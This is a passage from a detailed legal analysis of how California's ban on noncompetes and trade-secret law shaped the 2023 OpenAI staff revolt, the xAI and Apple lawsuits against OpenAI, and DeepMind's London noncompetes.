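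The two sides settled on Tuesday, and OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Altman had proposed returning as chief executive under a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors that week and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, though Nadella told the court that these were only suggestions.

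The staff got the chief executive they wanted, but not everything else the letter demanded. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation into his dismissal. If the directors had thought they had no choice, they would probably have conceded these points too.

### What the participants said under oath

Toner's testimony is the most direct evidence of how the board saw the threat. Luciano-Adams reports her saying that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Toner thought the offer made the threat to leave more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement".

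Before Microsoft's offer, the directors could hope that most employees would stay and that a new chief executive would rebuild the company. After it, they might lose nearly everyone to a for-profit company in which the nonprofit had no say. The board's duty was to the mission, so this was worse than an ordinary loss of staff, because the same people would go on building the same technology without the board's oversight.

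Toner was at odds with Altman by then, so she had no reason to exaggerate the strength of his position. But her account also makes Microsoft partly responsible for the board's retreat. It doesn't fully explain the timing, since Microsoft announced its offer on Sunday night and the board was reportedly still holding out a day later. The offer may have mattered mainly once the letter showed how many people wanted to accept it.

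Sutskever changed his mind sooner. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, according to Reuters. On Monday he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he then voted to reinstate Altman. He testified that he felt the company "would be destroyed" otherwise (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*), and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

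He had not decided that the accusations against Altman were wrong. He had spent about a year considering Altman's removal, and he repeated the accusations at the trial. His stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by 2026, also gave him a large financial interest in the company's survival, although he said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend.

Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because OpenAI's employees were already planning to quit en masse, which would be "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft". He had a motive to describe the offer as a rescue, since Microsoft was a defendant and Musk accused it of helping to engineer a coup. But his fear is easy to believe, because Microsoft had invested heavily in a company whose researchers could all leave.

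According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Satya Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or working for Google or Musk's company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said.

### Why Microsoft was a believable destination

With no enforceable noncompete and probably no notice period, an OpenAI engineer could have started at Microsoft the day after she resigned. But she could have joined any other company just as quickly, so this freedom does not explain why Microsoft's offer in particular affected the board's decision.

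Other companies also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI startup Inflection, posted "Come run with us!" An investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. These offers made it easier for any one researcher to leave. But for a board, losing 700 people to one company is different from losing 50 to ten, because people who scatter have to find new colleagues and start new projects.

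Microsoft could hire all the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave and keep them together under the chief executive they wanted. It had prepared space for them at the San Francisco office of LinkedIn, which it owns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO says "It wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow"*. Many of them would not have had to move. They would still have been working in California, so registering the new subsidiary in Washington State would not by itself have removed their protection under California law.

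Microsoft also had the computing power. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a new company founded by Altman would first have had to raise the money and find the machines. Employees who left for Microsoft would have been joining the company that owned the computers OpenAI already used. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire.

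If the staff had left for Microsoft, OpenAI's board would have depended for funding on the company that had just hired them. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, and Fortune (2023) doubted that it could stay in business without more cash from Microsoft, even though it was reportedly bringing in about $80 million a month by then. A new chief executive would have had to recruit several hundred people while asking Microsoft for the money to pay them.

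### Microsoft's license

Even without a noncompete, a researcher who joins a competitor risks a trade-secret suit. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology greatly reduced that risk for anybody who went there.

A company does not misappropriate a trade secret if it has the owner's permission to use it. For example, an OpenAI researcher might know an unpublished way of choosing training data. If she used it at Google, OpenAI could sue both her and Google, but Microsoft might already have a license from OpenAI to use it.

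Nadella testified that Microsoft had received OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" license to use its technology and sell products based on it, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. Microsoft could also place 20 employees inside OpenAI. WIRED reports that Nadella had pressed for the know-how in 2022, when he wrote to his staff that it made no sense to spend so much money "and not have control of destiny". Departing researchers take much of their value with them as know-how, so this term was unusually useful in November 2023.

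Nadella relied on the license from the start. On the day of the dismissal he said publicly that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need". A few days later he told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared.

Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology weakened the board in a way that no employment law could have fixed. Directors who lose their staff normally still control the company's technology, including its model weights, and can try to rebuild around it. OpenAI's directors would also have kept the weights, but Microsoft could have used the same technology and employed the people who made it.

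The license did not remove all the risk, because it was an agreement between two companies and did not necessarily release an employee from her own promise of confidentiality to OpenAI. She might also have known about work that the license did not cover. No court had to decide how far the license went. OpenAI's directors might also have objected that Altman's new team at Microsoft would break Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI. When Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI, it said that it "can now independently pursue AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contracts had restricted this.

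The companies have rewritten the terms twice since then, most recently in the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April.

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Yes, but OpenAI could sell its own products | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Models and products | Covered | Covered through 2032, including models made after AGI | Covered through 2032 |
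| Confidential research methods | Covered, as "know-how" | Covered until 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that comes first | The announcement gives no date |

Accounts of the trial differ on whether the 2023 contract already covered AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that it did, while Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft gained rights to AGI only in 2025.

Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models under the non-exclusive license, so the change does not make moving there riskier for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI can now license the same technology to other companies, and any company that got similar rights would also become a safer destination.

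The 2030 limit for research methods may matter more. The 2025 agreement defines these as the confidential methods used to develop models, and treats weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models separately. If that limit still applies, a researcher who moved to Microsoft in 2031 could work on the OpenAI models it had licensed, but using a secret training method from her old job would carry much more legal risk than in 2023.

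### Could it only have happened in California?

Vanham and Gordon published their article on November 22, just after the announcement of Altman's return. They say Sampsa Samila, a professor at IESE Business School who has studied how California's laws affect its technology companies, reminded them of the role those laws had played. They argue that the same revolt would have been "dead in the water" at Mistral, a French AI startup, or DJI, a Chinese drone maker, because noncompetes could have kept the staff from leaving.

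The word "only" is too strong even on the facts in the article, which lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as states with similar bans but sets them aside as "hardly tech hubs". The article's actual claim is that California is the only major tech center where employees could have made this threat.

None of the participants seems to have mentioned noncompetes. They don't come up in the staff letter, in Nadella's public statements from that week, or in the published accounts of what he, Toner and Sutskever told the court. Sutskever complained that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", but it is unclear from the reports whether any of that advice concerned the employees' freedom to leave. So there is no direct evidence that the directors thought about California's employment law.

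This is weaker evidence against Vanham and Gordon than it may seem, because the rule in *Edwards* was long settled and people rarely mention a legal obstacle they know does not exist. In a state that enforces noncompetes, the board's lawyers would probably have written to Microsoft as soon as Nadella announced he was hiring Altman. The press reports from that Monday describe investors considering legal action against the directors, but no legal threat by the directors against Microsoft or the staff.

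Nadella's testimony best supports the California explanation, though he did not put it in terms of law. He testified that hiring Altman's team was not his preference, but that he did it because the worst outcome would have been for everybody to leave for Microsoft's competitors. He also worried that recruiters would lure employees away one by one. Those fears made sense because OpenAI's staff could start work anywhere the next day. If every researcher had been under a twelve-month noncompete, Google and xAI could not have hired them so quickly, and Nadella would have had more time to negotiate with the board before offering anyone a job. California's law may therefore have both allowed the staff to accept Microsoft's offer and given Microsoft a reason to make it.

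However, the law alone can't explain the threat. Every other AI company in San Francisco operates under it, and their boards can usually replace a chief executive without 97 percent of the staff threatening to resign. OpenAI was unusual because a single outside company had the money to hire everyone, the computers they worked on, and a license to the technology they had built. Without Microsoft, the employees would have had to choose among scattered job offers and a startup that did not yet exist.

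A noncompete would also have been awkward to enforce against Microsoft, because OpenAI would have had to sue, or at least threaten to sue, the company that supplied its money and computing power. It would have addressed Sutskever's fear that OpenAI would be destroyed only if it had made employees less willing to resign in the first place.

### Whether the staff meant to go

Loyalty to Altman explains much of the threat to leave. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers who left on Friday had no offer from Microsoft when they resigned, and employees were telling Altman they would follow him before Nadella had announced anything, when leaving was still risky.

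People could sign Monday's letter without being loyal to Altman. Murati testified that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She still wanted him back, because she thought the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, in *The Verge*'s live blog of the trial). Sutskever also signed, although he had written the memo that accused Altman of lying.

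Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the jury the clearest account of signing the letter for another reason. She said she signed the threat to leave for Microsoft only because she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up there, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. She understood his return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Her reasoning makes sense, although she testified for Musk and had reason by then to distance herself from Altman.

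Pressure from colleagues probably added signatures. Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position, according to The Irish Times. Once 505 people had signed, an employee who refused risked standing out. Signing meant giving up very little, because signers said only that they "may" resign, and an employee would probably have had to leave anyway if everybody else did. The jump from 505 to 747 signatures in a day is consistent with many people waiting to see what others did, though some may not have seen the letter earlier.

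Visa rules would have made some employees more cautious about leaving. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Microsoft sponsors many such workers, so it would have been a much safer destination than a startup that Altman had not yet founded. But the visa rules gave her no reason to want to leave OpenAI. They are also federal, so she would have faced the same problem in any state.

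A pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. The sale explains employees' demand for his return better than their threat to leave, because neither moving to Microsoft nor staying at OpenAI under the board would have saved it. For the same reason, it gave them little incentive to stay once he was gone.

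Altman took the move seriously. On the night of his return, he wrote that joining Microsoft had clearly been the best path for him and the team when he decided on it that Sunday. At the trial, he said he had been tempted by the chance to do pure research there and could have had "a much easier life" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he returned to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people.

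Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have followed Altman to Microsoft, because he returned to OpenAI before they had to decide. The directors could not know either, but they had reason to take the threat seriously even if many signatories would have stayed. If only a third had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, probably including many of those closest to Altman and Brockman. The employees who had signed to hold the company together would then have had to decide whether to stay.

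## xAI and Apple against OpenAI: trade-secret suits over hired staff

A California lab can't stop its researchers from joining a competitor, but it can sue if they take its trade secrets with them. According to lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies are turning to these suits because engineers are in great demand and other intellectual property law protects AI technology poorly. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 over eight departing employees, and Apple sued OpenAI in 2026 after about 400 Apple employees had moved there. xAI lost, but Apple's suit is ongoing and has gone better so far, mainly because Apple makes detailed allegations about what people did after they joined OpenAI.

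### What the employer must prove

An employer can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, or both. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed in response to xAI's first complaint, summarizes the federal test. The employer must prove that it owns a valid trade secret and took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it.

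A defendant misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading somebody to break a promise of confidentiality, or by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. A lab does nothing unlawful if it discovers a rival's secret training method through its own experiments.

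The California act uses nearly the same definitions but gives defendants more protection. An employer must identify its secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents, so it can't sue first and then search a competitor's files for a claim. The act also displaces most other state-law claims based on the same facts, so an employer can't easily relabel a weak trade-secret claim as unfair competition. xAI and Apple both sued under the federal act, which has no explicit rule about identifying the secret first.

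An employer that wins can recover its own losses and the defendant's gains, and a judge can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was willful and malicious. But damages come years later, so a board losing its staff this week would care more about an injunction, especially whether a judge would keep the staff from starting their new jobs.

### Inevitable disclosure

A researcher who changes labs still remembers what she learned at the old one. Some American courts have applied the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, which allows a court to block an employee from a new job because she could not avoid using her old employer's secrets in it, even if she has taken nothing and intends no harm.

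The standard case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for the coming year when he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. A federal court in Illinois barred him from taking up his new duties for about five months, and the appeals court upheld the order. Redmond had not signed a noncompete. The judges applied Illinois law, although his job had been in California.

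California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had moved to its competitor Kwikset. Both companies sold locks through Home Depot, so his knowledge of Schlage's prices and plans was useful to Kwikset. The court refused to keep him out of the job. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the judges thought the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a noncompete, which California forbids. They also objected that it would bind the employee to a restriction he had never agreed to, imposed after he had left.

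This reasoning is especially strong for AI researchers. Almost everyone who trains frontier models knows something secret about how to do it, and their natural next job is to train models somewhere else. If that were enough for an injunction, a lab could stop nearly any of its researchers from joining a rival and would not need a noncompete.

The federal act has a similar limit, which applies in every state. A judge may forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, but may not prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions the judge places on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's right to work in their profession. Employers in states that accept inevitable disclosure can still try to use it under state law, but neither act gives employers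 that option in California.

A California employer that sues former employees over trade secrets in bad faith can be ordered to pay their legal fees. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), a state appeal court upheld an award of about $1.6 million in legal fees and costs against a company that had sued two former officers over a business they were only planning. The company had no evidence that they had misused its secrets, and the court agreed that it had sued in bad faith.

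### Levandowski's 14,000 files

An employer has a much stronger case if it can prove that someone copied its documents. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 files, many of them about lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. He resigned the next month and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber bought Otto later in 2016 and put him in charge of its own self-driving program.

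Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. It had records of the downloads and later obtained a report by investigators Uber had hired before buying Otto. The investigators had found that Levandowski still had Google files, so Uber had reason to suspect him. In May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its lidar work, but allowed the work to continue. Levandowski refused to testify, citing his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him that month.

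Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, by giving Waymo about a third of 1 percent of its shares, then worth about $245 million. In a separate contract case, partly about Levandowski recruiting his colleagues for a competing business, arbitrators awarded Google $179 million against him, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and in August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

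### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, according to OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025). xAI accused OpenAI of organizing the departures to obtain the source code and other secrets behind Grok, xAI's chatbot.

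xAI's most serious allegations concerned two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI said that both had copied its source code at around the time they accepted offers from OpenAI, and that both had been talking to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also said that the recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage location the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that by xAI's own account Li had put the code in his personal cloud account instead.

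Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)*, 2026), but only to eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin did not decide whether anybody had stolen anything, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly add up to a violation.

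xAI could have tied OpenAI to the alleged thefts in several ways. It could have shown that OpenAI itself received the secrets, but it did not allege that either engineer had handed over the code. It could have shown that OpenAI encouraged the thefts. Lin thought that the timing and the Signal messages were not enough to suggest this, since recruiters have ordinary reasons to talk to people they are hiring.

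An employer can also be liable for what its employees do at work, so xAI could have made its case by showing that Fraiture used the code once he started at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied it about a month before he started. But according to OpenAI, xAI also alleged that he had deleted it while he was still on garden leave. Lin held that having a secret does not show that a person used it. If possession were enough, she reasoned, companies would risk liability "every time they hired someone" who had secretly taken files from his last job (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

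The claims about the six other employees were even weaker. Courthouse News Service reports that two had kept work chats on their personal devices, one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and two were not accused of taking anything.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, and she refused, reasoning that a company should investigate before it sues (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). On March 17, xAI filed a new version that concentrated on Li and on what OpenAI asked him while recruiting him.

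On June 15, Lin dismissed that version too, this time without leave to try again. OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects and considered where he would fit best, which Lin called a "routine" part of hiring. She reasoned that otherwise a company could be liable just for asking a candidate about earlier jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI also alleged that Li had revealed secrets in an interview presentation, which OpenAI says never took place. Even if it did, Lin found nothing to suggest that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets.

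One objection to this standard is that it requires evidence from xAI that only OpenAI could have. Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, points out that if a company steals a customer list, the list's owner will notice when its customers start getting calls. But nobody outside a lab can easily tell whether the lab used a stolen training method in a new model. She suggests looking for indirect signs, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a patent application that resembles the plaintiff's work. A sudden jump would not prove much, though, because every lab's models improve every few months.

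Lin's approach probably lets some real thefts go unpunished. But a lower standard would let any lab that lost eight people to a competitor demand to see the competitor's code, and a lab that lost several hundred could demand much more. Other judges don't have to follow her ruling, though it fits well with *Whyte*.

### Xuechen Li

xAI had sued Li himself in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI, and this suit did much more damage. According to Bloomberg Law, xAI alleged that he had admitted stealing its secrets. Early in the case a judge issued a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer.

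The order is easier to reconcile with the federal rule against keeping people out of jobs because it was temporary and was based on evidence that Li had copied files, rather than on what he had learned at xAI. But xAI partly controlled the timing, because it had to confirm the deletion. Although the order was only supposed to delay Li, he lost the job because of it.

Tishler notes that the order later hurt xAI's case against OpenAI. Since Li never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

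Li may also face criminal charges, because the FBI has been investigating xAI's allegations. Tishler, in comments republished by her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, said prosecutors could use Li's answers to xAI's questions in the civil suit against him, but if he refuses to answer, xAI could ask the court to infer that the answers would have been damaging. He denies wrongdoing, and xAI's suit against him was still going on when OpenAI won in June, according to Konduparty (2026).

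A former employer can also sue an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, without involving the new employer. In one such case, Apple sued an engineer named Liu (not the Chang Liu in its suit against OpenAI), who settled by returning Apple's confidential information and paying damages, according to court papers published by 9to5Mac (2026).

The individual bears most of the risk. OpenAI had to pay its lawyers, but it kept the people who had joined it from xAI and won a final judgment. Li lost a job at OpenAI and still has to defend himself. This is partly because a person who copies a file has usually broken a promise by doing so, but the company that hires him has done nothing wrong until it encourages the theft, knowingly receives the secret or uses it.

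### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over trade secrets about hardware rather than AI models. OpenAI is developing its own consumer devices and has hired more than 400 former Apple employees. The other defendants are io Products, a device company that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two of those former employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer.

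*Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) summarizes the complaint. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop when he left in January 2026, found a security flaw that still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working on hardware for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that he taught an Apple employee, Alyssa Peng, how to copy files without alarming the security team. She joined OpenAI in April.

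The allegations about Tan matter more for OpenAI's liability, because he is one of its senior executives. Apple says he used its internal code names to question job candidates about unreleased products, and asked candidates to bring batteries, circuit boards and other parts to "show and tell" interviews. He also allegedly gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security procedures for departing staff, and advised them not to reveal where they were going so that they would keep their access longer. Apple also says OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing process by pretending that Apple had agreed.

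If Apple can prove this, it will have evidence that xAI lacked, because asking a candidate to bring in parts of an unreleased phone goes beyond asking what she worked on, which Lin held to be routine. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

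In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply until the trial, to stop OpenAI from acquiring, soliciting or using its proprietary information (Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Such an order would leave all 400 people in their jobs.

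OpenAI denies the allegations. It wrote in *Apple is getting this wrong* that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that it wished Apple had raised the matter before suing. Apple says it did so in a February letter that OpenAI never answered.

The judge, Edward Davila, has mostly sided with Apple on the early motions. On October 13 he ordered the defendants to hand over some evidence quickly, including their guides for interviewing Apple candidates and the messages between Liu and Peng. But he refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). OpenAI had complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, and Davila called the complaint "not entirely frivolous".

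The two sides' experts disagree about what Liu did. Apple's expert concluded that he used a file containing Apple trade secrets in March 2026, when he was already at OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he used such a file with any AI platform, which leaves open whether he used one in some other way.

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information. He was less keen on Apple's plan to inspect every device and file store that might contain its secrets, calling it a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that the inspections would cover only a small number of people, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

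OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continued. It also agreed to collect copies of the data on 14 employees' devices, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. By late November, Apple was saying that OpenAI had "been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". That order may only have made OpenAI's promise binding. Neither settles whether anyone stole anything, which is a question for the trial on July 19, 2027.

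OpenAI countersued on November 27, accusing Apple of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and had sent himself confidential files about an unreleased device. In an October filing, OpenAI said he had sent himself more than 100 files, some of them on his last day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple*, 2026). OpenAI says he then presented its plans to senior people at Apple, apparently at Apple's request (Hines, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and said in October that it had looked for OpenAI's information and found none.

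OpenAI defeated xAI by arguing that a company is not responsible for what a new hire did before he arrived, and Apple can now use the same argument against OpenAI. The words "at Apple's request" therefore matter legally, because OpenAI needs to prove that Apple asked for the secrets, or at least knowingly received them.

According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), OpenAI also alleges in its countersuit that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard to separate work and personal material when they leave. OpenAI says this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft whenever it wants to slow down a competitor. Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

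### Knowing and copying

In all these cases, the employer's evidence was strongest where someone had copied material. Waymo had a record of Levandowski's downloads, xAI traced its code to Li's personal account, and Apple has messages and file logs. None of the plaintiffs had much success arguing that a person simply knew too much to work for a competitor.

A training recipe can be a trade secret even if a researcher has only memorized it, but she has done nothing wrong until she discloses or uses it. If she copies it to her personal laptop against company rules, she has probably broken her contract and may have acquired the secret improperly, even before she uses it.

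Her old lab would also struggle to prove that she had used it, because telling a colleague "we tried that and it didn't work" leaves no trace on a server, as copying a file usually does. Knowledge of failed experiments can be very valuable in AI because large training runs are expensive.

There is a wide gray area between the recipe and the researcher's general skill. She may know roughly how much data to use, which kinds of data help and which warning signs to look for during training. Some of this is her lab's secret and some is what any good researcher would know after a few years, and she may not be able to tell which is which. A careful new employer will tell her to bring no documents and keep her off the most sensitive overlapping project for a while, though California doesn't make either step a condition of hiring her.

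### Suing several hundred people

Suppose that 700 people resign from a San Francisco lab on the same day to join a competitor. They have returned their laptops and taken no files. The board's lawyers can write to them and to the competitor about their duty of confidentiality, and demand that everyone preserve their messages. But if the lawyers ask a judge to keep the 700 out of their new jobs, their only argument will be that these people know the lab's secrets, an argument that *Whyte* and the federal act both reject.

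The number of departures alone would not strengthen the lab's argument. xAI could not persuade Lin that eight departures in quick succession suggested a plot, and when staff publicly walk out over a chief executive's dismissal, the dismissal is a more obvious explanation than theft. The lab could sue later if the competitor's next model seemed to depend on its secrets, but the board would have lost its staff long before then.

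In a real walkout, some people would probably take something. Apple has accused the two men it sued and at least 11 others of doing so, about 3 percent of the 400 who moved. The same share of the 747 people who signed OpenAI's staff letter would be about 24 people. This is only a rough estimate, because Apple has proved none of its accusations and may not have found everyone. People who leave in a hurry might also be more careless than people who plan a move for months.

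With evidence against 24 people, a board could get their devices inspected and might delay a few of them, as xAI delayed Li. If those few included the heads of research, the delay would hurt the competitor, but the competitor would still have more than 700 other people who could start work at once.

The suit would also take up the competitor's money and attention. Davila accepted that even the narrowed requests for evidence would be "onerous" for OpenAI. A federal judge went further in another California case this year, in which a company that supplies data to AI developers had interviewed and then hired a rival's employee. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying the information they had allegedly gained. A company the size of Microsoft can withstand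 such an order, but a startup trying to raise money might not, because investors would worry that a court could take away part of its technology.

The courts are also too slow to help a board in a crisis. OpenAI's board had five days in November 2023. Apple waited about ten weeks from asking for an injunction to getting OpenAI's promise, and it will have waited a year for a trial. A judge can issue a temporary order like the one against Li within days, but only against somebody who seems to have taken something.

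The threat would have been even weaker in OpenAI's own case, because Microsoft had a license to much of the technology. The board also wanted most of the signatories to stay, and suing them, or even threatening to, would have given them another reason to leave.

### Fear of a lawsuit

A lawsuit can frighten people even if it would fail. A researcher who has taken nothing and expects to win may still have to hire a lawyer, let experts copy her phone and answer questions under oath. Her new employer may pay for her defense, but it may also decide, as OpenAI did with Li, that she is no longer worth the trouble. A foreign engineer who loses the new job could have only weeks to find another visa sponsor.

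OpenAI has repeatedly accused its opponents of using this fear. In 2025 it argued that xAI's claims were meant to "intimidate current and former xAI employees", and it called xAI's request for a six-month pause an attempt to "bully" people who had left. It now says much the same of Apple. OpenAI is making these arguments as a defendant, and it has itself accused a former employee of stealing documents. But a lawsuit can scare a company's staff even if the company doesn't intend it to.

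There is little evidence about how many people such suits have deterred. Apple said in July that OpenAI employed more than 400 of its former staff, and OpenAI put the number at 400 in November. The similar figures don't establish that few people moved after Apple sued, because both are round numbers from opposing sides, and one counts current employees while the other counts everyone who has left Apple for OpenAI. Apple's reputation for protecting its secrets apparently did not deter the hundreds who moved before July, nor did its existing suit against the other engineer called Liu.

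Nathan and colleagues expect that trade-secret claims may increase as California closes off other ways of holding on to employees. Economists have studied whether these claims increased elsewhere after noncompete bans. If they did, a ban would help departing employees less than it seems to, because the added legal risk would offset some of the benefit of not having to sit idle between jobs.

That risk is probably much smaller for a person who leaves as part of a large group. When eight people left xAI, it sued one of them, and Apple has sued two of the 400 or so who went to OpenAI. A lab that lost 700 people would also have to choose whom to sue, and would most likely choose those who had copied files or organized the departure. An ordinary engineer who returned her laptop would have good reason to think the lab would not sue her. The organizers could not count on this. Levandowski's $179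 million debt to Google arose partly from recruiting his colleagues, and a dismissed chief executive who recruits his old team should expect lawyers to ask when he first contacted them.

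## Google DeepMind in London: noncompetes, notice periods and garden leave

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, has its headquarters in London and a large staff in California. Researchers in both places work on the same models, but only those in London can be bound by a noncompete. A researcher in London may have to wait months before she can work for a competitor, even if she has taken nothing from her old lab.

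### What DeepMind's contracts require

Most public knowledge of DeepMind's British contracts comes from an April 2025 Business Insider report. Unnamed former employees said six-month noncompetes were common among staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. Google kept paying at least some of them while they waited.

Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively. This confirms that it uses the clauses, but the evidence for their length comes from the former employees, who may have spoken up because the restrictions had hurt them. Nobody has published one of the contracts, and it isn't known how many London staff have a noncompete or how often Google waives it.

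Nando de Freitas, who led research teams at DeepMind before joining Microsoft, wrote on X a few weeks before the report that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes. He urged people not to sign such contracts. He knew DeepMind well, but he worked for a competitor that would gain if DeepMind's staff could leave sooner.

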